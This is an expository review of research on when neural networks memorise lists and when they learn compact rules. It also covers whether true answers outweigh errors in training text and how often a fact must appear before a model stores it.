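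Morris and colleagues also trained networks on real text, using web pages cut into 64-token sequences with all duplicates removed. The networks memorised small training sets sequence by sequence. Their predictions of new text got worse as the training set approached the limit of what they could store, then improved quickly once it passed that limit, at around 100,000 sequences depending on the network. With very large training sets, the networks could complete training sequences hardly more often than unseen ones, so their successes came from general patterns. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer store sequences individually has to save space by sharing information between them.

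On this account, a network with ten times the capacity needs ten times as much text before it generalises. But the timing of the switch does not prove that running out of capacity causes it, because a larger training set also takes longer to memorise.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, distinguished between the two explanations using a network with spare capacity. They showed a one-layer transformer 100 items, each with one of two labels, followed by a copy of one of these items without its label. The network could find the item in the sequence and copy its label, which is the general rule, or it could recall the label from earlier training, which requires a list. The network learned the list when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items and learned to copy when it had far more. When they trained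 the part of the network that stores labels separately, it could memorise sets of up to 50,000 items, so it had not run out of capacity at 10,000.

Their explanation is that the two mechanisms develop side by side, and each learns only from the errors that the other leaves. If the list is complete first, the network has no errors left from which to learn copying. Learning to copy takes the same time however many items there are, while the time needed to memorise them grows roughly as the number of items to the power of 0.7. So with enough items, copying develops first.

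The time needed to learn copying is proportional to sequence length, so the threshold should grow as the length to the power of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41. A shortage of room would not explain this relationship. Networks close to the threshold also ended up with either the rule or the list, depending on their random starting parameters, and rarely with something in between.

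The same theory offers an explanation for the list's return. Once copying works, few errors remain, so memorisation becomes very slow but continues. If weight decay acts on the copying mechanism, it gradually erodes that mechanism as the list takes over the training items. In a simplified version of the network, copying survived without this decay. Weight decay can thus work against a rule, even though it favours the rule in the experiments of Varma and colleagues. Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out that capacity matters in other networks. They also note that a very uneven distribution of items, with many rare ones, favours the rule, because the rare items remain unmemorised and keep producing errors from which the network can learn.

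### Measuring the two speeds separately

Song and Ye measured how fast small transformers memorise and how fast they generalise when trained on modular division. They trained the networks on half of all possible divisions modulo a prime p and tested them on the other half. With p = 113, the training half has 6,328 divisions, and storing that many random answers takes about 43,000 bits. Their networks held about 0.785 bits per parameter, much less than those of Morris and colleagues, so the figure depends heavily on the network and its training. At that rate, about 55,000 parameters are enough to store the whole training half.

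But many networks larger than this generalised straight away. For several primes, the smallest networks that mastered both halves had slightly fewer parameters than the list would need, so they must have learned something more compact.

Song and Ye then measured two times for each network size. The generalisation time is the number of passes through the training set before the network correctly answers 99% of the test half. The memorisation time is the number of passes it needs to learn 99% of an equally large set of random answers. The memorisation time depended almost entirely on how much of the network's capacity the random answers would fill. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes if the answers fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 if they fill half.

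Larger networks therefore memorise the same set much faster. They also generalise faster, but the gain is smaller, so at some size memorisation becomes faster than generalisation. In every run, networks began to memorise first close to that size. The predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988 across ten primes, although the change came in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. Measured learning times also predicted the change better than capacity alone did. The discrepancy varied with the training settings, and ten primes is a small sample, so the result supports the explanation but does not show that it can predict the size precisely.

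The fitted curves also implied that for primes above about 168, no network of any size would consistently memorise first. This was roughly right, as Song and Ye found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. So with enough contexts, extra parameters no longer made networks memorise before learning the rule. The larger networks that did memorise first still learned the rule later.

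### Two thresholds

Gibson, Cui and Reddy largely settle the dispute in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). They found that speed and capacity set different thresholds. Their tasks were Markov chains, random processes that move between ten states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. A network can predict the next state by counting which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also store the training chains and identify which one it is seeing.

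With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them and never learned to count transitions. This threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of the counting mechanism. It rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by telling part of the network which chain it was seeing. Slowing the counting mechanism did not change the network's capacity, so limited capacity cannot explain why the threshold doubled.

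With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the network first learned to count and later switched to the list. The switch took longer with more chains, and the time rose so steeply that, by extrapolation, it appears to become infinite at about 7,000. An independent estimate, based on the share of chains the network memorised, gives about 5,000.

Capacity seems to set this upper limit. In a simplified network, removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions lowered the limit tenfold. A network therefore first learns whichever strategy is faster to learn, and the list can later replace the rule only if the network has enough capacity.

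### The effect of spare capacity

Most of the evidence suggests that spare capacity weakens the pressure towards the rule. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider transformers used the list rather than the rule at larger numbers of tasks than narrower ones did. The fitted β fell exponentially with width, which means that the penalty on complexity was weaker in wider networks.

Diffusion models, which learn to generate data such as images by removing noise, show the same pattern. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), models with more parameters needed more training images to stop memorising and begin generalising. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), models of every size generalised before they memorised, but the period in between was shorter in wider models. The widest had memorised over 95% of the training examples after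 4,000 passes, while the narrowest had memorised barely 10% after 100,000.

Kataria's wider networks reached the rule slightly sooner, but they had all memorised their training sets beforehand. The experiment measures how quickly a network switches from a list to a rule, and it is weak evidence about whether extra capacity makes a network more likely to form a list in the first place. The larger transformer of Raventós and colleagues is a better counterexample to that idea, because its threshold did not change with width. This suggests that the effect of capacity can level off once a network is large enough.

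The pressure to learn a rule remains in large networks, because more contexts still make a list longer and slower to learn while the rule stays the same. Spare capacity mainly increases the number of contexts needed before a network learns the rule, or shortens the time before a list replaces it. The second effect matters less when a network sees each example only a few times. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) cites theory in which the time to memorise grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and conjectures that most practical training runs end before memorisation begins. A language model that reads most of its text about once may also stop training long before a list could replace a rule that covers many contexts. The small experiments are much less reassuring about a rule with few contexts that appear very often.

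Apart from those on real text and images, these experiments all use small networks on artificial problems, usually with only two serious strategies. In several of them, the rule is a method for reading the prompt, such as counting or copying, rather than stored knowledge about the world. More importantly, wherever there is a known rule, it is true by construction. The sums are correct, the labels in the prompt are the right ones, and the noise in the regression data is not biased toward any particular mistake. Varma and colleagues and Song and Ye use random answers, but these replace the rule instead of competing with it. The experiments therefore show when networks use a compact rule instead of a list, but they contain no human errors, and a network that learned a false rule from consistently false answers would pass the same tests.

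## When texts disagree, does the true answer win?

If half the texts on a question give the true answer and half give a false one, frequency alone favours neither. Krestnikov tested whether networks trained on such text favour the true answer anyway. A program generated 5,000 mathematical problems of four types (multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation). Each problem appears twice in the training text, in the same format, once with a correct step-by-step solution in English and once with a wrong one.

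In one version of the text, each wrong solution contains its own random error. In the other, the error is coherent: all wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule. Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters on each version, with four random initializations per size, and measured how much probability they assigned to the correct and wrong solutions.

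### Scoring against every possible error

Researchers usually test this by measuring pair accuracy, which is how often the network assigns a higher probability to a correct solution than to a wrong solution to the same problem. The largest network's pair accuracy was 87.4% when the errors were random.

Pair accuracy overstates a network's preference for the truth when an error can take many forms. For a typical problem, Krestnikov's program could have produced 12 different wrong solutions. If a network has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which error to expect, it gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution is then more probable than the wrong one in every pair, even though truth and error have the same total probability.

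Krestnikov's alternative is to add up all the wrong solutions:

aggregate share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)]

The sum includes every wrong solution the program can generate for that problem. A network that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%, however many forms the error takes.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Aggregate share, random errors | Aggregate share, coherent error |
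| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When errors are random, the truth gets more than half of the probability only at 86 million parameters. The margin there is nine points, compared with the 37 one would expect from pair accuracy.

The low figures for small networks do not mean that they favour errors, because a network that is poor at arithmetic gives some probability to wrong answers it has never seen, and the aggregate share counts all of them against the truth. To estimate this effect, Krestnikov trained networks on a related set of problems with no wrong solutions, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, so a small preference for truth in the smaller networks could go unnoticed.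 On another corpus, where each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution, the share was 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million. The two corpora give similar results for the largest network but different results for the middle sizes.

The truth has no advantage over a coherent error at any size. The shares slightly below 50% occur because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probability. For problems whose true and false solutions are the same length, the shares are 46.7% to 49.3%.

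Krestnikov found the same with Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program had replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Networks trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs gave the original a higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. Comparing pairs is a fair test here because each paragraph has only one false version. When the program replaced each name at random, each paragraph had too many possible false versions to add up their probabilities, and Krestnikov draws no conclusion from that condition.

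### Larger networks

Krestnikov repeated the comparison using the more recent Qwen3 design, with networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The test problems were all absent from the training text. The share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a coherent error. Networks of these sizes trained without errors scored at least 96.4%, so leakage was slight.

A sevenfold increase in parameters therefore left the truth's advantage roughly unchanged. All these networks were trained on the same amount of text, less than one full pass through 500,000 solutions, so the result does not cover the usual practice of increasing data and size together. The network's design may also matter. A 413-million-parameter network with the older GPT-2 design scored 51.2% against random errors, within the range that Krestnikov treats as neutral on these problems.

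### When errors outnumber the truth

A true answer can be in the minority and still be the most common single answer. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter networks on text that contained one, two or four random errors for every correct solution. A network that reproduced these frequencies would give correct solutions a share of 50%, 33.3% and 20%. The measured shares were 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%, so the share fell as errors were added but stayed above the frequency in the text each time. The margin seems to grow with the number of errors, but it grows less among solutions of equal length, and Krestnikov concludes only that it does not shrink.

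When a coherent error makes up most of the text, the model usually gives it a higher probability than the true answer. In a network with 3.5 million parameters, the false solution had the higher probability in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the text, and in 90% of pairs when it made up 80%. Each problem has only one false solution, so these figures do not have the flaw that affects pair accuracy with random errors. If the same holds for ordinary text, a mistake repeated by four writers does much more damage than four different mistakes.

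### Two experiments that did not measure compression

The first version of Krestnikov's paper argued that compression causes the preference for truth, and relied on an experiment with several false rules per problem type. For each problem, the program picked one of the rules at random. Every rule is short, but the text doesn't indicate which one applies, so an ideal code needs extra bits to record the choice: 1 bit per problem for two equally likely rules, and 3.3 bits for ten. The model should therefore prefer the truth more strongly as the number of rules grows.

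Pair accuracy rose from 47.0% with one rule to 79.1% with two and 90.1% with ten. But in the same networks, the aggregate share barely changed between one rule (47.9%) and two (47.8%), then fell to 38.7% with ten. Pair accuracy rose only because more rules spread the probability of error across more wrong answers. The fall in aggregate share is also partly an artefact, because a sum over more answers includes more of the network's general uncertainty. Krestnikov withdrew the experiment as evidence for compression and now uses it to show how much pair accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to compression.

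A second experiment varied the length of a single false rule. The rule multiplies two numbers and adds an offset from a fixed table, choosing the entry by the remainder when the first number is divided by the table's length. With the table 3, −2, 5, 1, for example, 8 × 7 becomes 56 + 3 = 59, because 8 leaves remainder 0, which selects the first offset, and 6 × 7 becomes 42 + 5 = 47, because 6 leaves remainder 2, which selects the third. A longer table makes a longer rule, so if length counted against a false rule, the truth should do better against a rule with 64 offsets than against a rule with one.

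The correct answer's share in the 86-million-parameter network rose from 55.6% with one offset to 71.8% with 64 when scored against only the one wrong answer in the text. It fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when scored against all the answers the table could give. As the tables got longer, the networks increasingly failed to learn them and spread their probability over many offsets, so the apparent gain again came from counting only one of the possible wrong answers.

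Networks generally don't favor the truth over coherent errors, but the table with a single offset is an exception. Its error is fully coherent because it adds the same number every time, yet the truth's share was above 50% at every network size and reached 62.6% in the smallest. Unlike the coherent errors in the main experiments, this false rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the remaining steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

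### Errors that a network can predict

Both withdrawn experiments changed how many wrong answers a network could spread its probability over. A newer experiment keeps the set of possible wrong answers fixed, at about 17 or 18 per problem, and changes only how the program chooses one of them. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem selects an entry from a table of ten offsets. A network can learn this rule and then predict the error.

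The true answer's share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% in networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 47.6% to 49.2% in the two sizes tested. When the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem, in a way that no network learned, the share was 53.2% to 56.1%, about the same as for random errors.

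The one-, two- and three-digit versions used the same ten-entry table of offsets, so they differed only in how hard it was to predict which offset applied. In the earlier experiment, increasing the number of stored offsets from one to 64 had not raised the truth's share. Krestnikov therefore attributes the change to whether a network can predict the error, not to the length of the false rule.

At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had nearly twice the probability of the wrong answer that the program had selected. The 43% share is below half only because the other wrong answers also received some probability, so it does not show that the false rule won. The networks may have leaned towards the false system, or their arithmetic predictions may just have been less certain, and Krestnikov's saved data cannot show which. A choice that is easier to predict also has a shorter description,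 so the result is compatible with a preference for whatever compresses best, but does not measure that preference. The single-offset table remains hard for any account based on prediction to explain, since no error is easier to predict.

### What remains of the break-even account

The best possible predictor of Krestnikov's text would score exactly 50% in the main experiments, whether the errors were random or coherent. Half of the solutions are wrong, so giving the truth more than half of the probability makes the code longer. Giving it 59% on every problem would add about 0.02 bits per problem compared with giving it 50%. The truth's advantage over random errors is therefore a small departure from ideal compression, and a preference for the shortest description of the text does not explain it. The advantage could arise because varied errors are hard for networks to model and some of their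 probability goes to strings that the program never produces, but no experiment has tested this.

The break-even number marks when it becomes worthwhile for a network to store a rule at all, which is a separate question from whether the true answer wins. A network can store the correct rule, use it to predict every correct solution, and still give the truth only as much probability as its frequency warrants. Krestnikov's results don't contradict the break-even calculation, and the coherent errors fit it well because the formula is the same for true and false rules.

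The calculation also suggests that the length of the false table should make little difference, because a rule has to be encoded only once. With at most 18 distinct offsets, each entry takes about 4 bits, so 64 entries take less than 300. Spread over the 1,300 or so problems in the test, that is about 0.2 bits each. Once the rule has saved more bits in encoding the text than it takes to encode itself, its length has no further effect on how probable its answers should be.

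Krestnikov has withdrawn the stronger claim that a network will favour the truth in proportion to how much shorter the truth is than the alternative, and keeps only the contrast between errors a network can predict and errors it cannot.

These corpora also lack two features of ordinary text that might favor the truth. The first is that facts depend on each other. When Krestnikov added checks that linked problems of different types, pair accuracy against a coherent error rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest network and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the largest. We would expect this if a false rule becomes a disadvantage once other text has to agree with it, but the evidence is weak because Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share for this condition. The second is context. Nothing in a problem indicates whether a correct or a wrong solution will follow, whereas a reader of ordinary text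 can often tell a careful source from a careless one. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed with a one-layer transformer that when true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a network can lower its loss by learning to tell them apart.

### Choosing the most common answer

What a model writes depends on how much probability the truth receives and on how a program picks from the model's probabilities. The main setting for this choice is the temperature. At temperature 1, the program picks each option with the probability the model gave it. Lower temperatures raise the chance of the most likely option, and close to zero the program almost always picks it. If three options have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%.

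Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used this setting to get a network to play better chess than any of the players it learned from. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next characters in records of online games, without giving them the players' ratings or the rules. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 networks both played at around 1500. The 1500 network did not outplay the players it learned from.

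Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator sampling at temperature 1 cannot outperform the best player it imitates, provided that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. Drawing a move from the combined probabilities is then the same as picking a player at random and copying that player's move. The average quality of such moves is the average over the players, which cannot exceed the quality of the best one.

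At a low temperature, the network instead plays the move with the highest combined probability, which amounts to a vote. Suppose three of ten players would find the best move and the other seven would each make a different blunder. The best move wins with three votes. If four of the seven would make the same blunder, that blunder wins. Errors were also split among many forms in Krestnikov's experiments, but there the split inflated pair accuracy, while here it improves the moves the network actually plays.

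The vote matters most in a few positions. In games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than five points in some positions. The network found the best move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to improve because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. In common positions, the moves in that network's training data were less diverse than the weaker players' moves, but a comparison of three datasets is weak evidence.

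Low temperature also affects the answers of Krestnikov's networks. When the 86-million-parameter networks wrote out their likeliest solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a coherent error. Part of that gap could arise because random errors are split among different wrong answers, so the right answer can be the likeliest more often without becoming more probable.

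### Choosing the right source and combining sources

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model can outperform all its sources. The first is the vote, which they call skill denoising. In skill selection, the model relies on whichever sources know the topic, and in skill generalization, it combines knowledge from different sources to answer a question that none of them could. To test these separately, they invented many facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about others.

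In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. A network trained on the writing of 100 such experts completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's 20%. On average, 20 of the 100 experts state a given fact correctly, while the other 80 give many different false versions, so the true version is usually the most common.

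Selection can work even when non-experts share a misconception, as long as people write mostly about what they know. A lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. If each writes 80% of the text on their own field, a model that copies the text's frequencies is right 82% of the time in both fields, while each person averages 70% across the two. The proof by Zhang and colleagues that a model needs a low temperature does not apply here, because it assumes that the same people write equally often about everything. In the experiments of Abreu and colleagues, networks came close to perfect accuracy with enough specialised experts, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they did not know.

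Generalization was much harder. One expert might know who employs a person, and another might know where that employer has its headquarters, but no expert knew both. A network with a billion parameters had learned nearly all of the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of combined questions that a single expert could answer. It correctly answered 34% of new questions that combined facts from different experts, against 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. When the network first wrote down the intermediate fact, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues left false beliefs out of this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the network can reject them.

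### Learning the rule behind the answers

A vote doesn't require a world model, because a table counting how often each answer appears would give the same result. Such a table couldn't answer a question that nobody had answered before. Chess is a partial exception, since most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, and a network has to apply what it learned from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as the removal of errors and don't present it as evidence that a network can find solutions beyond human experts.

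A clearer way to tell a vote from a rule is to ask a question whose only answer in the training data is false. A model that relied on a vote would repeat the false answer. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) ran this test with modular addition, the remainder task used in the grokking experiments. They trained small two-layer networks on half of all sums modulo 97, with only one answer per sum, after replacing the answers to 35% of those sums with random ones.

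With suitable weight decay, the networks gave the correct answer even to sums they had seen only with false answers. Their accuracy on the training data settled at about 65% because they no longer reproduced the false answers, while their accuracy on unseen sums was 100%. Without weight decay, the networks repeated the false answers they had seen but still solved the unseen sums almost perfectly.

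Doshi and colleagues found that neurons whose weights followed a regular wave encoded the rule, while irregular neurons stored the false answers. Removing the irregular neurons made the networks worse at repeating the false answers but left their performance on unseen sums intact. The networks had learned something close to a rule with a list of exceptions. When nearly all the answers were false, or when there were too few training examples, the networks memorised all the training examples and did no better than chance on new sums.

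Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained models on half of all sums modulo 113 and raised the proportion of false answers to 80%. The break-even formula suggests that the rule is still worth storing at that level. Listing an answer takes 6.8 bits, and with 80% exceptions the rule saves about 0.65 bits per sum. This comes to roughly 4,200 bits over the 6,384 training sums, and a program for modular addition can be much shorter than that.

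The networks had learned the rule, although their answers hardly showed it. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights, the reduced network solved unseen sums almost perfectly. In the full network, the stored false answers had interfered with the rule. Once networks were big enough to fit all the training answers, including the false ones, larger networks generally did better on unseen sums, provided the training settings suited them.

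This is good evidence that a network can learn a true rule even when random errors far outnumber the correct answers. Liu and Lu could recover the rule easily only because they knew what it should look like. When they instead selected whole neurons by a general measure of importance, accuracy improved much less. The false answers in both sets of experiments were random, so the networks had no false rule to learn in place of the true one.

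A chess model can also play weak moves when it has most of the information needed to find better ones. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a network that imitates players of a chosen rating, in positions where it blunders at low rating settings and finds the best move at high ones. Retraining only its final layer raised its accuracy at the lowest settings from 14.4% to 82.8%, so most of what it needed to find the best move was already present in the earlier layers while it was imitating a weak player.

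## How often must a fact appear before a model keeps it?

Storing an arbitrary fact, such as a birth date, saves bits only if the text repeats that fact. Whether a model should store the fact depends on how often it appears and on what else the model could store in the same space.

### How much a network can hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained transformers on biographies of invented people to measure how many facts a network can store. A program randomly chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun. These facts total 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name. The program then put them into varied English sentences. Because the facts were random, the networks could not compress them with a rule, so Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate from the loss how many bits a network must have stored.

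When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. A network learned nearly all the biographies if they required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures per fact, networks stored at most about 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made little difference. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits more than halved it.

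An exposure here is one statement of the fact in any wording, so one pass through the text can include many. Repeating one fixed biography 1,000 times worked slightly worse than stating the same facts in 1,000 different ways, because the networks used some of their capacity on the fixed sentences. After training on questions and answers about half of the people, most networks could also use the stored facts to answer similar questions about the other half.

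A model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate, from a rough word count, that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real facts from a table of 10 million companies, such as each company's founding date, legal representative and longitude. They counted a set of facts as memorised if the network reproduced at least 95% of them exactly. The number of facts a network could memorise grew in proportion to its size. It also grew with the number of passes through the data, levelling off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the networks could hardly memorise any set to that standard.

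Lu and colleagues found the same proportional growth for facts from Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion statements. They extrapolated that memorising all of them would take 100 passes and a trillion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. This estimate is very rough, because the largest network they trained had half a billion parameters. It also conflicts with Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate less than it seems to, since 15 billion statements would not fit into 14 billion bits even at one bit each.

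Work on factual knowledge usually starts from these measurements. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the range between Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter and the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues measured on random strings to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they recall. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cautions that both figures describe well-trained networks at particular dataset sizes and are not general laws about how capacity changes with the amount of data.

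### Competition for space

The capacity figures come from networks trained only on facts. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of the training text and described 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the networks to learn much about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the networks stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they had without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, they stored about three quarters as much as they had with 100 exposures and no junk. Junk that repeatedly described only 1,000 people did no harm.

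When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss in capacity at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They compare the token to a domain name such as Wikipedia's. The networks weren't told what the token meant, but could learn from the text that the passages after it were worth storing. Those passages were worth storing because their facts recurred, not because they were true, so a label should work equally well on a site that keeps repeating the same falsehoods.

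Learning one kind of fact can also displace another. Lu and colleagues trained networks on both company longitudes and book authors, and found that the networks learned the more frequent kind of fact at the expense of the rarer kind. The order of training mattered even more. A network trained only on book authors recalled 76.1% of them, but after further training on longitudes alone it recalled none.

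*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes a network's capacity as fixed, so whatever the network uses for structure, such as grammar and general patterns, is not available for arbitrary facts. However, ordinary text always has more structure to learn, so a network that learned all of it first would never store a fact. To find out which facts a network stores, one has to compare how much the next bit of capacity would save if used for structure with how much it would save if used for a fact.

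### The threshold frequency

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for an ideal learner, which reaches the lowest loss possible with its capacity. The paper likens this learner to someone packing a knapsack of limited size with the items that are most valuable for the space they take.

Suppose a fact has exposure frequency f, meaning that a fraction f of the predictions in the training text require it, and its answer takes b bits. Storing the answer uses b bits of capacity and saves b bits each time the fact comes up. The average saving is f·b bits per prediction, or f for each bit of capacity. Since the saving per bit of capacity doesn't depend on the answer's length, a 15-bit birth date and a 7-bit field of study must reach the same minimum frequency to be worth storing.

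For ordinary web text, the saving from each further bit gets smaller as the network grows. Experiments typically find that the loss follows a power law,

loss = C + A·M^(−α)

where M is the network's capacity, C is the loss that would remain at unlimited capacity, and A and α are constants that depend on the text. The slope of this curve gives the saving from one more bit:

Aα·M^(−α−1)

An ideal learner gives each bit of capacity to whichever use saves more. It stores the fact only if f is larger than the saving on web text, so the threshold frequency is

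f_threshold = Aα / M^(α+1)

(This assumes that nearly all of the training text is web text. If facts make up a sizeable share r, the right-hand side has to be multiplied by 1 − r.)

Gu and colleagues measured α at about 0.283 for their web text, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, making a model ten times larger lowers the threshold by a factor of 10^1.283, or about 19. They measured an exponent of 1.152 directly from recall, which gives a factor of about 14. If the smaller model keeps only facts that account for at least one prediction in a million, the larger model keeps facts that account for as few as one in 14 to 19 million.

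The theory also predicts that a network will learn a collection of equally frequent facts almost all at once as its capacity grows. For example, suppose that the collection takes up 15 million bits, and that in a network with a capacity of 100 million bits, one more bit would save twice as much on web text as on these facts. That network stores none of the facts. At about 172 million bits, the saving on web text has halved and the two uses are equally good. Every further bit goes to the facts, because their saving stays the same while the saving on web text would keep falling. The network has stored the whole collection at 187 million bits, which is about 9% more capacity than it had at 172 million, when it stored none.

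When the training data contains no web text, there is no frequency threshold. All of the model's capacity goes to the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the number of facts stored grows in proportion to the model's size, as did Lu and colleagues.

### Sudden jumps in recall

Gu and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia networks with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They mixed biographies of invented people, each containing five facts, into a large collection of web pages. The mixing ratio is the share of the training text that comes from the biographies. They tested recall by giving each network the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "'s birthplace is", and checking whether its most likely continuation was exactly right.

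In one set of runs, networks of up to 410 million parameters were trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. At each share of biographies in the training data, from 0.1 to 0.4, the smaller networks recalled almost nothing, but above a certain size recall rose quickly to over 60%. That size was smaller when the share of biographies was higher.

Changing the mixing ratio for a network of fixed size had a similar effect. Averaged over three runs, a network with 70 million parameters recalled 0.4% of the facts at ratios up to 0.2, which is no better than guessing. It recalled 0.8% at a ratio of 0.25, 7.3% at 0.3, 27.5% at 0.35 and 58.1% at 0.45. A network with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. The pattern also appeared at 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, though in much shorter runs with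 fewer biographies. The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so the jumps are not merely a result of counting exact answers.

The networks that failed had enough capacity to hold the facts. The five facts in each biography amount to about 46 bits, so 320,000 biographies take roughly 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 70 million parameters could hold 140 million bits. When biographies made up 80% of the text, a network of this size recalled 87% of the facts.

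Recall rose less abruptly than the theory predicts. At a ratio of 0.45, the 70-million-parameter network still recalled little more than half of the facts. One likely reason is that it had not finished learning, so Gu and colleagues checked whether longer training would also help below the threshold. They trained the same network at a ratio of 0.2 on 512 billion tokens, 16 times as many as before. Recall stayed near zero even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times.

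They also measured how much training the network needed to reach a given level of recall at different ratios. From 0.8 down to about 0.4, halving the ratio roughly doubled the training needed, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. Below that, the training needed rose much faster. At a ratio of 0.25, reaching 40% recall took more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios. One cannot tell from these runs alone whether a network below the threshold would never learn the facts or would only take impractically long.

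The threshold also appears when networks learn a procedure instead of arbitrary facts. Gu and colleagues replaced some of the documents in a mathematical collection with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points. Networks again went abruptly from failing to succeeding as their size or the mixing ratio increased. In one run, the training examples covered less than 5% of the 99 million possible problems, yet the network solved 60% of problems drawn from the full range, so it had learned a procedure rather than memorized a list of answers. A model may therefore learn a general rule only if the rule covers enough contexts to be more efficient than a list and comes up often enough to be more useful than other uses of the same capacity.

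### Exposure count and exposure frequency

In Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments, 1,000 exposures to each fact were enough to fill a network with facts, while in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, 3,000 exposures achieved nothing. The results differ because of what else the networks were learning. Allen-Zhu and Li used only biographies, so storing a fact never meant giving up something more useful. Gu and colleagues also trained on web text, and the network could use the same capacity to predict that text better.

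Low frequency alone therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning a fact. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's comparisons, each of 10 million people accounted for a ten-millionth of the text. After 100 exposures to each person, networks with at most half a billion parameters had stored about 1 bit per parameter. Gu and colleagues trained a network with 410 million parameters on text in which 1.28 million biographies made up a fifth of the total, so each biography was about one part in 6.4 million. It was trained on each biography about 200 times and learned almost none of them, even though each had a higher frequency and more exposures than the people in Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison.

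A model keeps a fact only if the fact makes up a large enough share of the training data to justify the capacity it takes up, and also appears enough times for the model to learn it. The share required depends on the competing text and the size of the network. Doubling the training set without changing its composition doubles the number of times each fact appears but leaves its share the same. This helps the model learn facts above the required share, but does little for those below it.

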